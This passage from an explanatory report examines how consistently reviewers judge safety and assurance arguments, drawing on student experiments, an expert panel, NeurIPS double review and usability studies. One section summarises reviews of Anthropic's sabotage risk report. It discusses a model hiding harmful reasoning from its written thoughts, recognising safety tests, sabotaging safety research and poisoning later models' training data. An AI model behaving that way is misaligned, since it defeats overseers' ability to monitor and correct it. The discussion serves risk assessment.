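These figures are root-mean-square differences. Cyra and Górski squared each difference, averaged the squares and took the square root, which gives large changes extra weight. A value of 1 could mean that every answer changed by one level the second time, or that a quarter of the answers changed by two levels and the rest stayed the same.

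If someone picked levels at random each time, their answers would change by about 2.4 on the confidence scale and 1.6 on the decision scale. The students' answers changed by roughly two-fifths of that on confidence, and by between two-fifths and just over half on the decision. If the students used only part of the scale, this comparison makes them look more consistent than they were, because picking at random among three neighbouring levels gives a change of about 1.15. However, the experimenters varied the premises' ratings widely, so the students probably had reason to use most of the scale.

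The decision figures may be slightly too high. At "lack of confidence" all four decisions mean the same thing, but a formula in the paper treats that answer as "acceptable". If Cyra and Górski used the formula here, a student who moved from "lack of confidence" to "rejectable with very low confidence" would have counted as moving three levels despite hardly changing their mind.

Even so, the result is striking because the task was simple. The argument was short, the premises' ratings were fixed, and the same person answered the same question twice. The second confidence rating typically differed from the first by about one level, which in the middle of the scale is the difference between "low" and "high".

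### From one person's stability to agreement between people

Variation in one person's repeated answers does not measure agreement between people. If one student always answers "acceptable with high confidence" and another always answers "rejectable with high confidence", neither student's answers vary, but the two disagree completely.

It does give a rough minimum for disagreement. Like the two pump reviewers who each slipped one time in ten, two students with the same underlying view would still disagree. They would differ by about one level of confidence, which is how much each student differs from their own earlier answers. Any lasting difference between their views would add to that.

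The published figures also imply a rough maximum for the disagreement between students in the group that judged several independent arguments for one claim. The tuned formula for that group gives a single answer to each question, and the eight students' answers typically differed from it by 1.06 levels on confidence and 0.80 on the decision. Two students who are each 1.06 levels from the formula's answer can be at most about 2.1 levels apart, which happens when they are on opposite sides of it. Not every pair among eight students can be on opposite sides, so the maximum for the average pair is lower, at about 1.6. If all eight answered the same questions, two students therefore typically differed by 1.0 to 1.6 levels on confidence and 0.6 to 1.2 on the decision. Cyra and Górski do not report the differences between students, which they could have calculated from their data.

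These limits apply only to the students who remained after Cyra and Górski dropped seven of the 31 from the analysis. One had cheated on the repeated questions, presumably by copying the earlier answers, and others had left questions blank. The rest gave answers that the experimenters considered unreasonable, such as accepting a conclusion with high confidence when its premises could be rejected with high confidence. They rejected that answer partly because it differed greatly from the rest of the group's answers.

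Removing people because they disagree with the group makes the group look more united, so the maximum of 1.6 is too low for everyone who took part. The effect on repeat variation is less certain. A student who answered carelessly would probably have changed their answers more than the others, so removing them lowers the figure. But a student who read the scale backwards could have given the same answers each time, and removing that student raises it. Cyra and Górski do not say how many students they dropped for each reason. Some groups may also have lost more students than others. If the three groups began with about ten students each, the one that finished with six lost about four.

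Dropping these answers makes sense for tuning a formula, but nobody removes a professional reviewer from an approval process for disagreeing with colleagues. Professionals' greater experience may make them more consistent than the students, but they also have to judge the evidence themselves, in arguments that can run to hundreds of pages.

### Twelve experts and one safety system

Experienced assessors were clearly split in one experiment. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, asked 12 experts from several European countries to judge how likely a particular safety function was to fail when needed. The function was part of a safety-critical system described in a public case study from a European nuclear research project. All 12 experts were familiar with such systems, and some had spent many years developing or assessing them.

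Engineers often group such functions into bands called safety integrity levels (SILs). A SIL 2 function fails between 0.1% and 1% of the times it is needed, and a SIL 1 function fails between 1% and 10% of the time.

The experts gave judgments at four points:

1. After a 20-minute presentation of the system and the safety function.
2. After each expert had asked for more information and received, individually, whatever was available.
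3. After a group presentation of everything that any of them had received.
4. After a discussion in which they could compare their decisions.

The order is useful because it separates two causes of disagreement. At the second point, experts who had asked for different documents were judging from different information, like the two pump reviewers, only one of whom had read the appendix. By the third point they all had the same information but had not yet discussed their decisions, so any remaining disagreement came from how they weighed it, or from repeat variation. Comparing the spread of judgments at these two points would show how much of the disagreement came from differences in information. Bloomfield and colleagues do not make this comparison or give the spread at each point in their text. They were studying the shape of experts' uncertainty, and they devote only a few sentences to the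 results.

Three of the 12 experts were "doubters", who gave the system a very high failure rate. The others were about 90% confident that it was at SIL 2 or better. A developer who chose one of the 12 at random to review this system would have had a one in four chance of getting a doubter. A developer who chose two at random would have had a 41% chance of getting one doubter and one of the others.

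A study of twelve experts and one system is too small to estimate how common such splits are. The experts were responding to a presentation and supplementary documents, and may have relied on general knowledge of similar systems as much as on any argument. Still, they were the kind of people who assess real systems, and a quarter of them differed widely from the rest in their confidence.

### The same confidence can conceal a disagreement

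The experts who were 90% confident in SIL 2 still had an expected failure rate of about one in 100, which is the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 1. The remaining 10% of their belief was spread over much higher failure rates, which pulled up the average.

Two reviewers who both report 90% confidence can disagree about the risk. As an invented example, suppose that A and B are both 90% sure that a system is at SIL 2 or better. Both think that it fails on 3 occasions in 1,000 if they are right. If they are wrong, A thinks that it fails on 20 occasions in 1,000, and B thinks that it fails on 500.

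- A's expected failure rate is (0.9 × 0.003) + (0.1 × 0.02) = 0.0047, or about one in 210.
- B's expected failure rate is (0.9 × 0.003) + (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.0527, or about one in 19.

A's figure is within the SIL 2 band and B's is well into SIL 1, but a study that recorded only how confident A and B were would report perfect agreement.

Bloomfield and colleagues calculate how widely the expected failure rate can vary for the same statement of confidence. If a reviewer is 90% confident that the failure rate is below one in 100 and gives no further detail, the most pessimistic reading is that the rate is exactly one in 100 if the reviewer is right, and that the system always fails if the reviewer is wrong. The expected failure rate is then (0.9 × 0.01) + (0.1 × 1) = 0.109, or about one in nine. The most optimistic reading is that the system never fails if the reviewer is right, and fails only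 slightly more often than one time in 100 if the reviewer is wrong. The expected failure rate is then just over one in 1,000, which is lower by a factor of about 100.

Anyone comparing reviewers' confidence in a claim about failure rates should therefore ask each reviewer for at least one more number, such as their confidence that the failure rate is below one in ten. B would give a lower number than A. This is harder for a claim that is not measured on a scale, such as the claim that a hazard analysis is complete, but reviewers can still say how badly wrong they think the claim might be.

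### Four language models that rated four cases

Yu and colleagues had four language models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) rate four assurance cases from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed) on each of the four stages of review in the GSN standard. They tried three wordings of the instructions and ran each combination five times. The ratings measure quality, which is close to confidence but not the same, since a model could rate a case as badly written and still assign high confidence to its conclusion.

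The models' average ratings were fairly similar, between 2.5 and 3.75, but Fleiss' kappa was close to zero for every combination of stage and instructions. The 12 values ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, and nine were negative. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models reach similar overall ratings but interpret quality quite differently. Their data are too limited to support such a strong conclusion, for three reasons.

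There were only four assurance cases. If the calculation treated each case as one item, and the models mostly chose between two neighbouring ratings, random ratings would often produce kappas anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4. If it counted each case's five runs separately, making 20 items, the range would narrow to about −0.18 to 0.18. All 12 values are inside both ranges, so they don't show agreement better than chance. But with only four cases, a moderate amount of real agreement could easily have gone unnoticed.

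The cases may also have been too similar. All four came from published research, and none seems to have been much better or worse than the others. As with lopsided verdicts, kappa tends to be low when the cases differ little. Suppose four models rate four cases and always give a 3, except that one model gives one case a 2 and another model gives a different case a 4. Three-quarters of the pairs of ratings match exactly, and the rest differ by one point. Because nearly every rating is a 3, chance agreement is 77%, and kappa is −0.10. Most people would call these invented ratings consistent, yet their kappa is lower than all but two of the values in the study.

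Finally, Fleiss' kappa ignores the order of the ratings, so if one model always rated a step higher than another, they would never match, even if they ranked the four cases identically. This matters because the models differed in severity. With the simplest instructions, DeepSeek-R1's ratings averaged about 3.6 and GPT-4.1's about 2.6. The lowest kappa in the study came from the combination with the widest gap between the highest and lowest average ratings, 3.75 and 2.6. The models also apparently gave some half marks, because some of the averages, such as 3.075, are impossible for 20 whole-number ratings. Unless the researchers rounded the half marks, the calculation would have treated 3 and 3.5 as a complete mismatch.

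Similar average ratings are weak evidence that the models agreed, because a model that rates four cases 2, 2, 4 and 4 has the same average as one that rates them 4, 4, 2 and 2. The individual ratings, or a weighted kappa, would help show whether they agreed. Yu and colleagues report only averages over the five runs, so readers also cannot tell how much each model's ratings varied from one run to the next.

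All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, and their developers have since replaced them with much more capable ones, so the figures may not hold for current models. The question matters in practice because some researchers want language models to supply confidence figures. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) points out that outsiders find it hard to trust subjective probabilities they cannot reproduce, and proposes a panel in which language models play the experts. Such a panel might give the same answer every time and still differ from a panel built on other models.

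### Parallel reviews of an AI developer's risk report

AI developers have begun to publish reviews of their own risk arguments, and in one case two teams reviewed the same argument. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) introduces a trial safety case by Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models. The report concludes that there is a very low, but not completely negligible, risk that Claude Opus 4 will act on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It was reviewed by an internal team at Anthropic and by METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI models. Neither team's approval was required, since Anthropic (2025) notes that nothing in its safety policy yet depended on the report.

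According to Bowman and colleagues, both teams endorsed the assessment of the risk but doubted some of the reasoning and evidence. The report's lead author said in a talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, that the internal team disagreed with some of the framings but agreed with the conclusion.

A reviewer can agree with a claim while disputing its support. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR scored 16 claims separately on whether the reasoning was rigorous, whether the evidence was adequate, and whether METR agreed. It agreed outright with 14 claims and mostly agreed with the other two. It found at least one significant problem with the support for each of five claims, including three it agreed with outright.

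| Claim | Reasoning | Evidence | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 adds very little to catastrophic risk | Significant issue | Significant issue | Yes |
| Little of the risk comes from targeted sabotage of safety research | Sufficient | Significant issue | Yes |
| Little of the risk comes from poisoning the training data of later models | Sufficient | Significant issue | Yes |
| Opus 4 cannot reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks | Significant issue | Sufficient | Mostly |
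| Opus 4 is unlikely to have stable dangerous goals | Significant issue | Sufficient | Mostly |

METR's main objection concerned the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. Anthropic argued that a model with harmful aims would have revealed them there or elsewhere in its behaviour. METR replied that training might have taught the model not to write such thoughts down, so hiding them would take no complex planning. The model might also recognise safety tests without writing that down, which would make good test results less reassuring than Anthropic supposed.

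In the terms used for the pump argument, this is an undercutting defeater. METR could not refute it, and it slightly reduced METR's confidence. METR accepted the conclusion anyway, largely because earlier models had caused no such trouble and Opus 4 had limited abilities. Both points appear in Anthropic's report, but METR relied on them more than on the safety tests. So the two organisations reached the same conclusion for somewhat different reasons.

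The two reviews' agreement is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems, because the reviewers did not work independently. METR received a draft of the internal review soon after starting its own, and both teams went through several rounds of revision with the report's authors. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, compared with 9 and 3 in the published version, mainly because Anthropic had addressed many of them. The published reviews therefore judge an argument that the reviewers had helped to revise. This process is a good way to improve a risk report, but measuring agreement would require each team's judgment of the first draft, written before it had seen the other team's review.

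One episode suggests that the two teams' first judgments might have differed more than their final ones. METR asked how much Anthropic's training might have discouraged the model from revealing harmful thoughts in its written reasoning. Anthropic first answered that the effect was negligible, then investigated further, found that the effect might not be negligible, and revised parts of the report. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's admission that its internal miscommunication on the subject "became clear only in response to questions from METR". The internal team had not exposed the error, although it had access to the same information as the report's authors.

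Neither organisation put a number on the risk, so their agreement is hard to interpret. METR calls the risk "low" in its summary and "very low" later in the same document. Anthropic calls it "very low, but not completely negligible". Two readers could both accept Anthropic's wording even if one took it to mean one chance in 1,000 and the other one in a million. Bowman and colleagues write that they do not accept every concern in the two reviews, and that more time and discussion might have resolved some of the disagreements.

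### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

METR's later reviews distinguish more sharply between agreeing with a conclusion and accepting the argument for it. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but considered several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer deciding before release would not have had that evidence.

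Two months later, in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that the risk of catastrophe from AI systems automating research and development was very low. But METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in the original report. Later evidence persuaded it that Opus 4.6 could not do such work in key fields. This evidence included METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any of those fields.

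METR believed the claim, but if confidence means belief based on the argument, its confidence was too low for it to accept this argument. A reviewer with the same judgment who had read only Anthropic's report would probably have reached the opposite verdict.

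## What do experiments on other kinds of expert review show?

The studies of assurance arguments so far are too small to show how often reviewers disagree. Researchers in some other fields have had several people judge each of dozens or hundreds of items, which gives firmer figures. Those figures are only analogies for assurance review, some much closer than others.

### Rating the reasoning in intelligence reports

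The closest match is intelligence analysis, where reviewers also judge reasoning. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons, the US intelligence agencies adopted written standards for analysis, Intelligence Community Directive 203. An office under the Director of National Intelligence scores reports against them. The standards include describing the quality of sources, separating evidence from assumptions, considering alternatives and arguing logically.

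Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, tested whether different people apply these standards consistently. They recruited 41 postgraduate students who were familiar with marking schemes but had never used the intelligence scale. The students rated 27 reports, each a written solution to one of six reasoning puzzles. Three students rated each report on eight criteria, most of them on a scale from poor to excellent, and the researchers added up the ratings into a score out of 24. Two students who rated the same report differed by 5.4 points on average.

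The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation. It is 1 if raters always give a report the same score, and 0 if two scores for the same report are no more alike than scores for different reports. The result was 0.29, with a 95% interval from −0.33 to 0.65.

That figure, 0.29, describes the average of three students' scores. Marcoci and colleagues do not state this, but their interval matches the formula for an average of three raters. A single score is less stable than an average, so the figure for one student is lower: 0.29 / (3 − 2 × 0.29) ≈ 0.12.

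In a second experiment, 36 new students first practised in groups of two or three. Each group had 45 minutes to read the materials and agree on ratings for a practice report. The members of each group then separately rated the same new report. Agreement rose to 0.61 for the average of three students' ratings, which converts to 0.34 for one student's. On the 13 reports that appeared in both experiments, the average gap between two students fell from 5.6 points to 4.1.

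Marcoci and colleagues attribute the improvement to the practice, but part of it could have come from how they selected the reports. They picked the 13 on which the first students had agreed least. Some of those reports had probably received unusually scattered ratings by chance, so agreement would have tended to rise with any new raters.

The students who rated each report all came from one group that had practised together. If some groups had settled on lenient standards and others on strict ones, scores would be similar within each report and different between reports. The intraclass correlation would then be high even if the students could not tell a good report from a bad one. Differing standards can't be the whole explanation, because the students' scores also moved closer to those of experts, with the correlation rising from 0.29 to 0.61. But only ten reports had three raters in the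 second experiment, and the interval for agreement runs from −0.10 to 0.89.

Practice helped most with the criteria for expressing uncertainty, handling alternatives, discussing implications and using visual material. It did not help with the description of sources, the accuracy of judgements or the logic of the argument. Those three criteria are the closest to what a reviewer of an assurance argument has to judge.

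Agreement also depended on how the ratings were combined. Under an alternative rule, a report earned an overall grade only if it reached that grade's minimum level on every criterion, so one low rating could lower the grade. Applying this rule to the ratings from the first experiment reduced agreement from 0.29 to about zero. Reviewers who reject an assurance argument because of its weakest claim are using a similar rule.

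Experts agreed with each other more than students did. The intraclass correlation was 0.56 for a single expert's scores and 0.79 for the average of three experts' scores. However, the experts belonged to the team that had written the reports and had spent a long time discussing the puzzles, so their judgements were not independent.

The puzzles also contained all the information needed to solve them, whereas a reviewer of the infusion pump argument has to know about free flow from a source outside the argument.

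### Two committees for the same paper

NeurIPS, a large annual conference on machine learning, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. On each committee, a submission almost always had at least three reviewers, and an area chair weighed their reviews and recommended a verdict. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, analyse the 2014 experiment, which they ran as the conference's chairs. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report the larger 2021 experiment.

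| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Opposite verdicts | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Kappa (derived) | 0.33 | 0.34 |

Authors withdrew 118 of the 580 papers after seeing the reviews, so the committees could not disagree on those. The committees disagreed on 26.6% of the remaining papers in 2021, with a kappa of 0.31.

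In both years, each NeurIPS committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Acceptance was the less common verdict there, but for assurance arguments rejection is probably less common. If reviewers of assurance arguments disagreed as often about the less common verdict, a second reviewer would accept about half of the arguments that the first rejected.

The committees agreed even less about rarer judgements. In 2021, one set of committees chose 29 papers for special presentation and the other chose 25, with 3 in common. Reviewers in the two sets flagged 23 and 22 papers for ethical review, also with 3 in common, or 7% of the 42 papers flagged in total. Flagging a paper is closer to searching for defects than giving a verdict is, because the reviewer has to notice a problem that nobody has pointed out.

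On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous, but the two committees reached opposite verdicts. So unanimity within a review team doesn't guarantee that another team would agree.

Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the area chairs and senior area chairs about the 203 papers that received opposite verdicts, and got answers on 99. The explanations resemble the three possible reasons for a split verdict on the pump argument. Some papers were borderline, and one committee was more generous. On others, the committees disagreed about how serious the limitations were. Sometimes one committee found a significant problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

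In 48% of the multiple-choice answers, respondents said the paper could have gone either way and there was no real disagreement. In another 45%, they stood by their own committee's decision, and in only 7% they thought the other committee was right. Area chairs had also marked some verdicts they would be willing to change. Disagreement falls from 23% to 16% if two verdicts count as agreeing whenever such a change would have made them match.

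Differences in strictness explain little of the disagreement. Cortes and Lawrence fitted a model to about 6,000 scores from 2014. It divides the variation in scores into the quality that reviewers agree on (1.28), each reviewer's general strictness (0.24) and each reviewer's opinion of the particular paper (1.27). Strictness accounts for 9% of the variation and opinions of particular papers for 46%. Some of that 46% may be variation that would appear if a reviewer scored the same paper twice. The model cannot separate this from lasting opinion because reviewers scored each paper only once.

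Under the model, the committees' average scores would correlate at about 0.75 if three reviewers on each committee had formed their opinions independently. The actual correlation was 0.55. One possible reason is that reviewers on the same committee influenced one another, which would count in the model as agreement about quality. In that case, three reviewers who confer would provide less information about quality than three who work separately.

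Huang (2026) writes in *The Review Lottery* that the two NeurIPS experiments are still the only direct measurements of this kind at a machine-learning conference. Huang used public scores from ICLR, a similar conference, to simulate a second committee for papers submitted from 2017 to 2025. The simulated committees disagreed on 20–25% of papers, with no robust trend over time. The method probably understates disagreement, since it gave 21.9% when Huang matched it to NeurIPS 2021, where the real figure was 26.6%.

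In a test modelled on the NeurIPS experiments, *APRES* (2026) found that language models disagreed with each other less often than the human committees did, especially when the models came from the same family. However, related models may miss the same problems, just as reviewers with the same training may.

Citations provide a late and imperfect check on conference reviewers' judgement. Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence found no significant correlation between the scores of accepted papers and their citation counts. Among rejected papers that had appeared elsewhere, higher scores were associated with more citations. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. However, citations measure influence, and a paper with a faulty argument can be influential, so this is only weak evidence that assurance review can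 serve its main purpose of stopping poor arguments.

### Searching for usability problems

Usability evaluation is a better comparison for lists of defects. An evaluator inspects a product, or watches people use it, and lists whatever is likely to confuse or obstruct users. Different evaluators produce markedly different lists, which researchers call the evaluator effect. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John had four evaluators analyse the same four videotaped sessions. The evaluators found 93 problems in total. All four found 20% of these, and 46% were on only one person's list.

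Hertzum and Jacobsen reviewed eleven studies in *The evaluator effect* (2003) and found that the average overlap between the problems two evaluators found ranged from 5% to 65%. Experienced evaluators disagreed as well as novices, and they disagreed about severe problems as well as cosmetic ones.

Much of that range comes from differences in what the evaluators looked at. Sauro, in *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?*, collected 33 results with a median overlap of 27%. The median was 59% when the evaluators had watched the same sessions, but there were few such studies and some were tiny. Three of the higher figures came from a single paper with two evaluators per product.

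A larger study by Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen (2014), *What you get is what you see*, used 19 experienced professionals in two groups, with average overlaps of 30% and 31%. Sauro, Atkins and colleagues added these two results in *Is What You See What You Get?* and reported that the average for evaluators who watched the same sessions had dropped from 59% to 48%. However, the 59% is a median and the 48% appears to be a mean. The median of the enlarged set is 42%.

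Sauro and colleagues had four evaluators watch 16 videos of people booking a flight. The problems the evaluators listed overlapped by 41% on average, after the researchers removed 23 entries that they did not consider real problems, such as design suggestions. With those entries included, the overlap would have been about 36%.

The two reviewers in the Greenwell study overlapped by 18% on the same documents, below every usability result for shared sessions. However, crediting reviewer A with every instance of the repeated inference raises the overlap to 42%, about the same as the usability median.

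Usability research also gives an idea of how much extra reviewers help. *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation* (2025) cites an early study in which individual evaluators found 20–50% of the problems and groups of five found 55–90%. If five people each had an independent 20% chance of finding any given problem, together they would find 67% of the problems, or 97% if each had a 50% chance. The real groups did somewhat worse, presumably because some problems are hard for everyone to see.

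This comparison may make assurance review look better than it is. Usability evaluators can see a user hesitate or click the wrong button, whereas argument reviewers have no such cue when a premise is missing. On the other hand, argument reviewers can point to a particular claim or inference, which should make it easier to tell whether two of them have found the same defect. Only one of the studies in Sauro's collection defined when two descriptions counted as the same usability problem.

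### Judging safety without learning the answer

Engineers who assess safety are closer to assurance reviewers in subject matter than any of these groups, but they rarely find out whether they were right. In *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, Strigini (1996) draws on psychological research to argue that experts' judgement deserves trust only if they have seen many similar problems, learned the correct solutions and had evidence good enough to predict those solutions.

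Some safety claims are so extreme that it is almost impossible to learn from experience which systems will meet them. Suppose an engineer judges that a system will fail less than once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. To base that judgment on experience, the engineer would need to have seen a number of similar systems that convincingly achieved that rate. Strigini therefore finds it more reasonable to trust an expert who says a system will fall short, since that expert may well have seen similar systems fail. By the same reasoning, a reviewer's experience is a better basis for rejecting an extreme safety claim than for accepting one.

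Strigini expects experts to be fairly reliable at spotting errors in a design or analysis, because people are good at recognising signs of a familiar fault. Omissions are harder to spot, because an expert judging whether a hazard analysis is complete has to rely on memories of what complete and incomplete analyses looked like. He acknowledges that his sources favour a pessimistic view of human judgement, and his survey does not measure how often safety experts disagree.

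### How well do the comparisons fit?

The conditions of review differ in ways that could raise or lower agreement.

| | Intelligence experiments | NeurIPS | Usability studies | Assurance review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Solution to a puzzle | Conference paper | Videos or a product | Argument and evidence, sometimes hundreds of pages |
| Time | One session | Usually hours | About two hours of video in one study | Up to months |
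| Contact with authors | None | Written replies | Usually none | Often several rounds |
| Cost of wrong acceptance | None | A weak paper appears | Users struggle | Possibly deaths |
| Is the truth learned? | Yes, the puzzles have answers | Partly, through later work | Partly, through more testing | Seldom, except after accidents |

More time and more contact with the developer should help assurance reviewers clear up misunderstandings, which would bring their judgements closer together. The length of the material pushes their judgements apart. Contact with authors can also increase disagreement if the authors treat reviewers differently. For 50 papers at NeurIPS in 2021, the authors commented only on the reviews from the committee that had given the higher score.

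The consequences of a wrong acceptance might make all reviewers more careful, or might make some of them demand far more certainty than others.

The existing data on assurance arguments allow only a rough comparison with these experiments. When two people rated defeaters written by a language model, their kappas ranged from −0.02 to 0.44. The intelligence experiments gave 0.12 and 0.34 for individual students, both within that range. But rating a short objection is a much smaller task than reviewing a whole argument, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

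A regulator could test these analogies by sending some arguments to two separate teams, as the NeurIPS experiment did with papers. If the teams disagreed on about a quarter of the arguments, 72 arguments would be enough to estimate the disagreement rate to within ten percentage points. Kappa would still be uncertain by about ±0.26 if the verdicts were as unevenly split as at NeurIPS.

### A plausible range

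The usability studies suggest that when two people examine the same material, their lists of defects will overlap by about 30% to 75%, with 40% more typical than 60%. If they concentrate on different parts of a long argument, the overlap could easily be below 20%.

Two individual reviewers' overall scores correlated at 0.12 among untrained students and 0.56 among experts who had worked together. NeurIPS reviewers were in between, at 0.46 before any adjustment for how strict each reviewer was. Agreement tends to look worse once scores become verdicts. In 2021, the two NeurIPS committees' average scores correlated at 0.59, but the kappa for their verdicts was only 0.34. A kappa between 0.1 and 0.5 therefore seems plausible for verdicts on assurance arguments, although nobody has measured it.

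Suppose two reviewers each accept 85% of the arguments they see. The acceptance rate is invented, and the kappas come from the range above.

| Kappa | Opposite verdicts | Share of one reviewer's rejections that the other accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23% | 77% |
| 0.33 | 17% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 43% |

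## How do unstated standards lead reviewers to different verdicts?

Reviewers sometimes disagree because they are answering different questions. Suppose a regulator asks A and B whether the pump argument gives enough confidence that the alarm prevents overdose. Unless the regulator has explained what confidence means, how much is enough and how to treat gaps in the argument, A and B must decide these points for themselves. They may do so without noticing that they had a choice, and then their reports will not mention what they decided.

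Practitioners recognise the problem. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) asked 19 people who had contributed to real assurance cases how they assess confidence. Nine raised subjectivity as a difficulty, and ten said the results were hard to interpret. The researchers got these counts by labelling passages in the interview transcripts, so other interviewees may have shared the concerns without mentioning them.

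### What does "confidence" mean?

Reviewer A has worked on a dozen similar pumps whose alarms all performed well, and is 95% sure that this alarm also prevents overdose. Reviewer B judges only how well the argument supports that conclusion, and reports low confidence because the field data come from another pump. A and B may hold the same beliefs about the pump. A third reviewer might instead answer whether they would sign the approval. In its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR kept confidence in the conclusion separate from confidence in the argument for it.

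Published methods for measuring confidence differ in the same way. Diemert and colleagues describe several, and a score of 0.8 for the pump argument would mean something different in each:

- As a probability, it means that the reviewer thinks there is an 80% chance that the top claim is true.
- Some methods divide the reviewer's opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. A belief of 0.8 leaves 0.2, which could be reason to think the claim false or could just be undecided.
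- "Baconian" methods, named after the philosopher Francis Bacon, count defeaters. Here 0.8 means that the developer has answered eight out of ten.

The count is a poor guide to the probability that the top claim is true. If the two unanswered defeaters are free flow and the quieter speaker, a reviewer could report 0.8 and still think the top claim more likely false than true.

One difficulty raised in the interviews was how to tell whether a result of 0.82 is enough to deploy a system. Only six of the 19 practitioners used confidence assessments to support deployment decisions. For the other 13, a reviewer's confidence may have had little to do with the final verdict.

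Ratings remain ambiguous when words replace the numbers. Nair, Walkinshaw and colleagues (2014), in *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Assessing Confidence in Safety Evidence*, propose a method that combines a reviewer's answers to detailed questions into a rating from "very low" to "very high". In their worked example, the reviewer's belief in the trustworthiness of a list of hazards is 9.9% "medium", 45.2% "high" and 28.1% "very high", with 16.8% undecided. They report the result as "medium", which they call the median, although the median rating in the usual sense is "high". They took the median of the five percentages (two of which are zero), which is 9.9%, and reported the rating with that percentage.

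They also conclude from the 9.9% that the reviewer has "very low" confidence in the assessment itself, although the reviewer had committed 83% of their belief. This may only be a slip in an example, but someone who saw the words without the calculation could not detect it.

### How much evidence is enough, and what else counts?

B wanted another 99 tests without a failure because of a calculation that takes the first 200 at face value. In practice, reviewers also consider who produced the evidence and how, but they often don't say so in their reports.

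In earlier interviews with safety experts, Nair and his co-authors found that assessments varied substantially between experts. Experienced experts often began with an overall opinion of the evidence. When the interviewers asked further questions, they found that this opinion rested on many secondary factors, most of which the experts would normally have left unstated. The table applies some of these factors to the pump.

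| Factor | What a reviewer might ask about the pump |
|---|---|
| Tools | Was the test rig suitable for forcing over-delivery, and did the engineers use it within its limits? |
| People | Did the authors of the hazard analysis have experience of infusion pumps, and did somebody else check their work? |
| Process | Had the team used this method of hazard analysis before, and did anyone review the outcome? |
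| Past use | Has anyone relied on the same field data in a similar safety case? |
| Fit with the claim | Can response times from the earlier pump support a claim about this one? |

Even experts trying to list such factors may leave some out. Nair and colleagues based their first list on the interviews, then found three more factors when they compared it with 16 checklists from the aerospace, avionics, railway and defence industries. One was whether the engineers had used a tool within the limits of its qualification.

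Suppose reviewer A visited the laboratory that tested the pump and was impressed, while reviewer B remembers a project on which the same laboratory's rig recorded alarms that had not sounded. A writes that the test evidence is adequate, and B writes that it is weak. The developer could answer B's objection with a calibration record, but B has not stated that objection. Anyone comparing the two reports might conclude that B wants more tests, but more tests on the same rig would not change B's mind.

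An author's experience is a reasonable guide when a reviewer cannot check the work directly, as often happens with a long hazard analysis. A reviewer who has checked the analysis line by line has less reason to adjust their confidence because of who wrote it. Two reviewers can therefore be right to give the same author's experience different weights if one has read the analysis more closely.

Weights alone can change the result. As an invented example, suppose A and B both give the process behind the hazard analysis 90 out of 100, and the people and the tools 40 each. A gives the process a weight of 0.6 and the other two 0.2 each, so A's average is 70. B weights all three equally and gets 57. On the scale that Nair and colleagues use, A has "high" confidence and B has "medium", though they agree on every factor. (Their own formula is more complicated than an average, but it also depends on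 weights that the reviewer can change.)

Their method makes these judgments visible, but nobody has shown that it makes reviewers more consistent. Nine practitioners answered a questionnaire about it after a presentation and a video, and most thought it would lead to more accurate assessments.

### Does missing evidence count as a defect?

The pump argument leaves out who ran the 200 tests. If the engineers who designed the alarm also tested it, a reviewer might trust the results less. B records the omission as a defect because the developer is responsible for making the case. A assumes the developer has the information, and asks for it.

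Two published methods treat missing information in opposite ways. Nair and colleagues let a reviewer who knows nothing about the development team leave it unrated, and the calculation counts the missing rating as uncertainty in the final result. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) presents a stricter method for scoring the security of AI software projects. If an assessor cannot find evidence of a security measure in the files where it should be, the measure scores 0, as if the assessor knew it was absent.

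Either rule is defensible. The stricter one prevents developers from benefiting by leaving things out and is easier to apply consistently, but it can make a well-run project look careless. Many security measures leave no trace in a project's public files, which is why Huang and colleagues tested only 15 of the 62 measures on their list. Reviewers who follow different rules will reach different verdicts even if they agree about what is missing.

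### How charitably should a reviewer read a gap?

The pump argument also lacks the premise that two minutes of the fastest possible delivery is harmless. A charitable reviewer might supply it, reasoning that a competent manufacturer would have checked something so basic, but this risks accepting an argument for reasons the developer never gave. A stricter reviewer lists the omission as a defect, and can fill a report with objections that the developer could each answer in a sentence.

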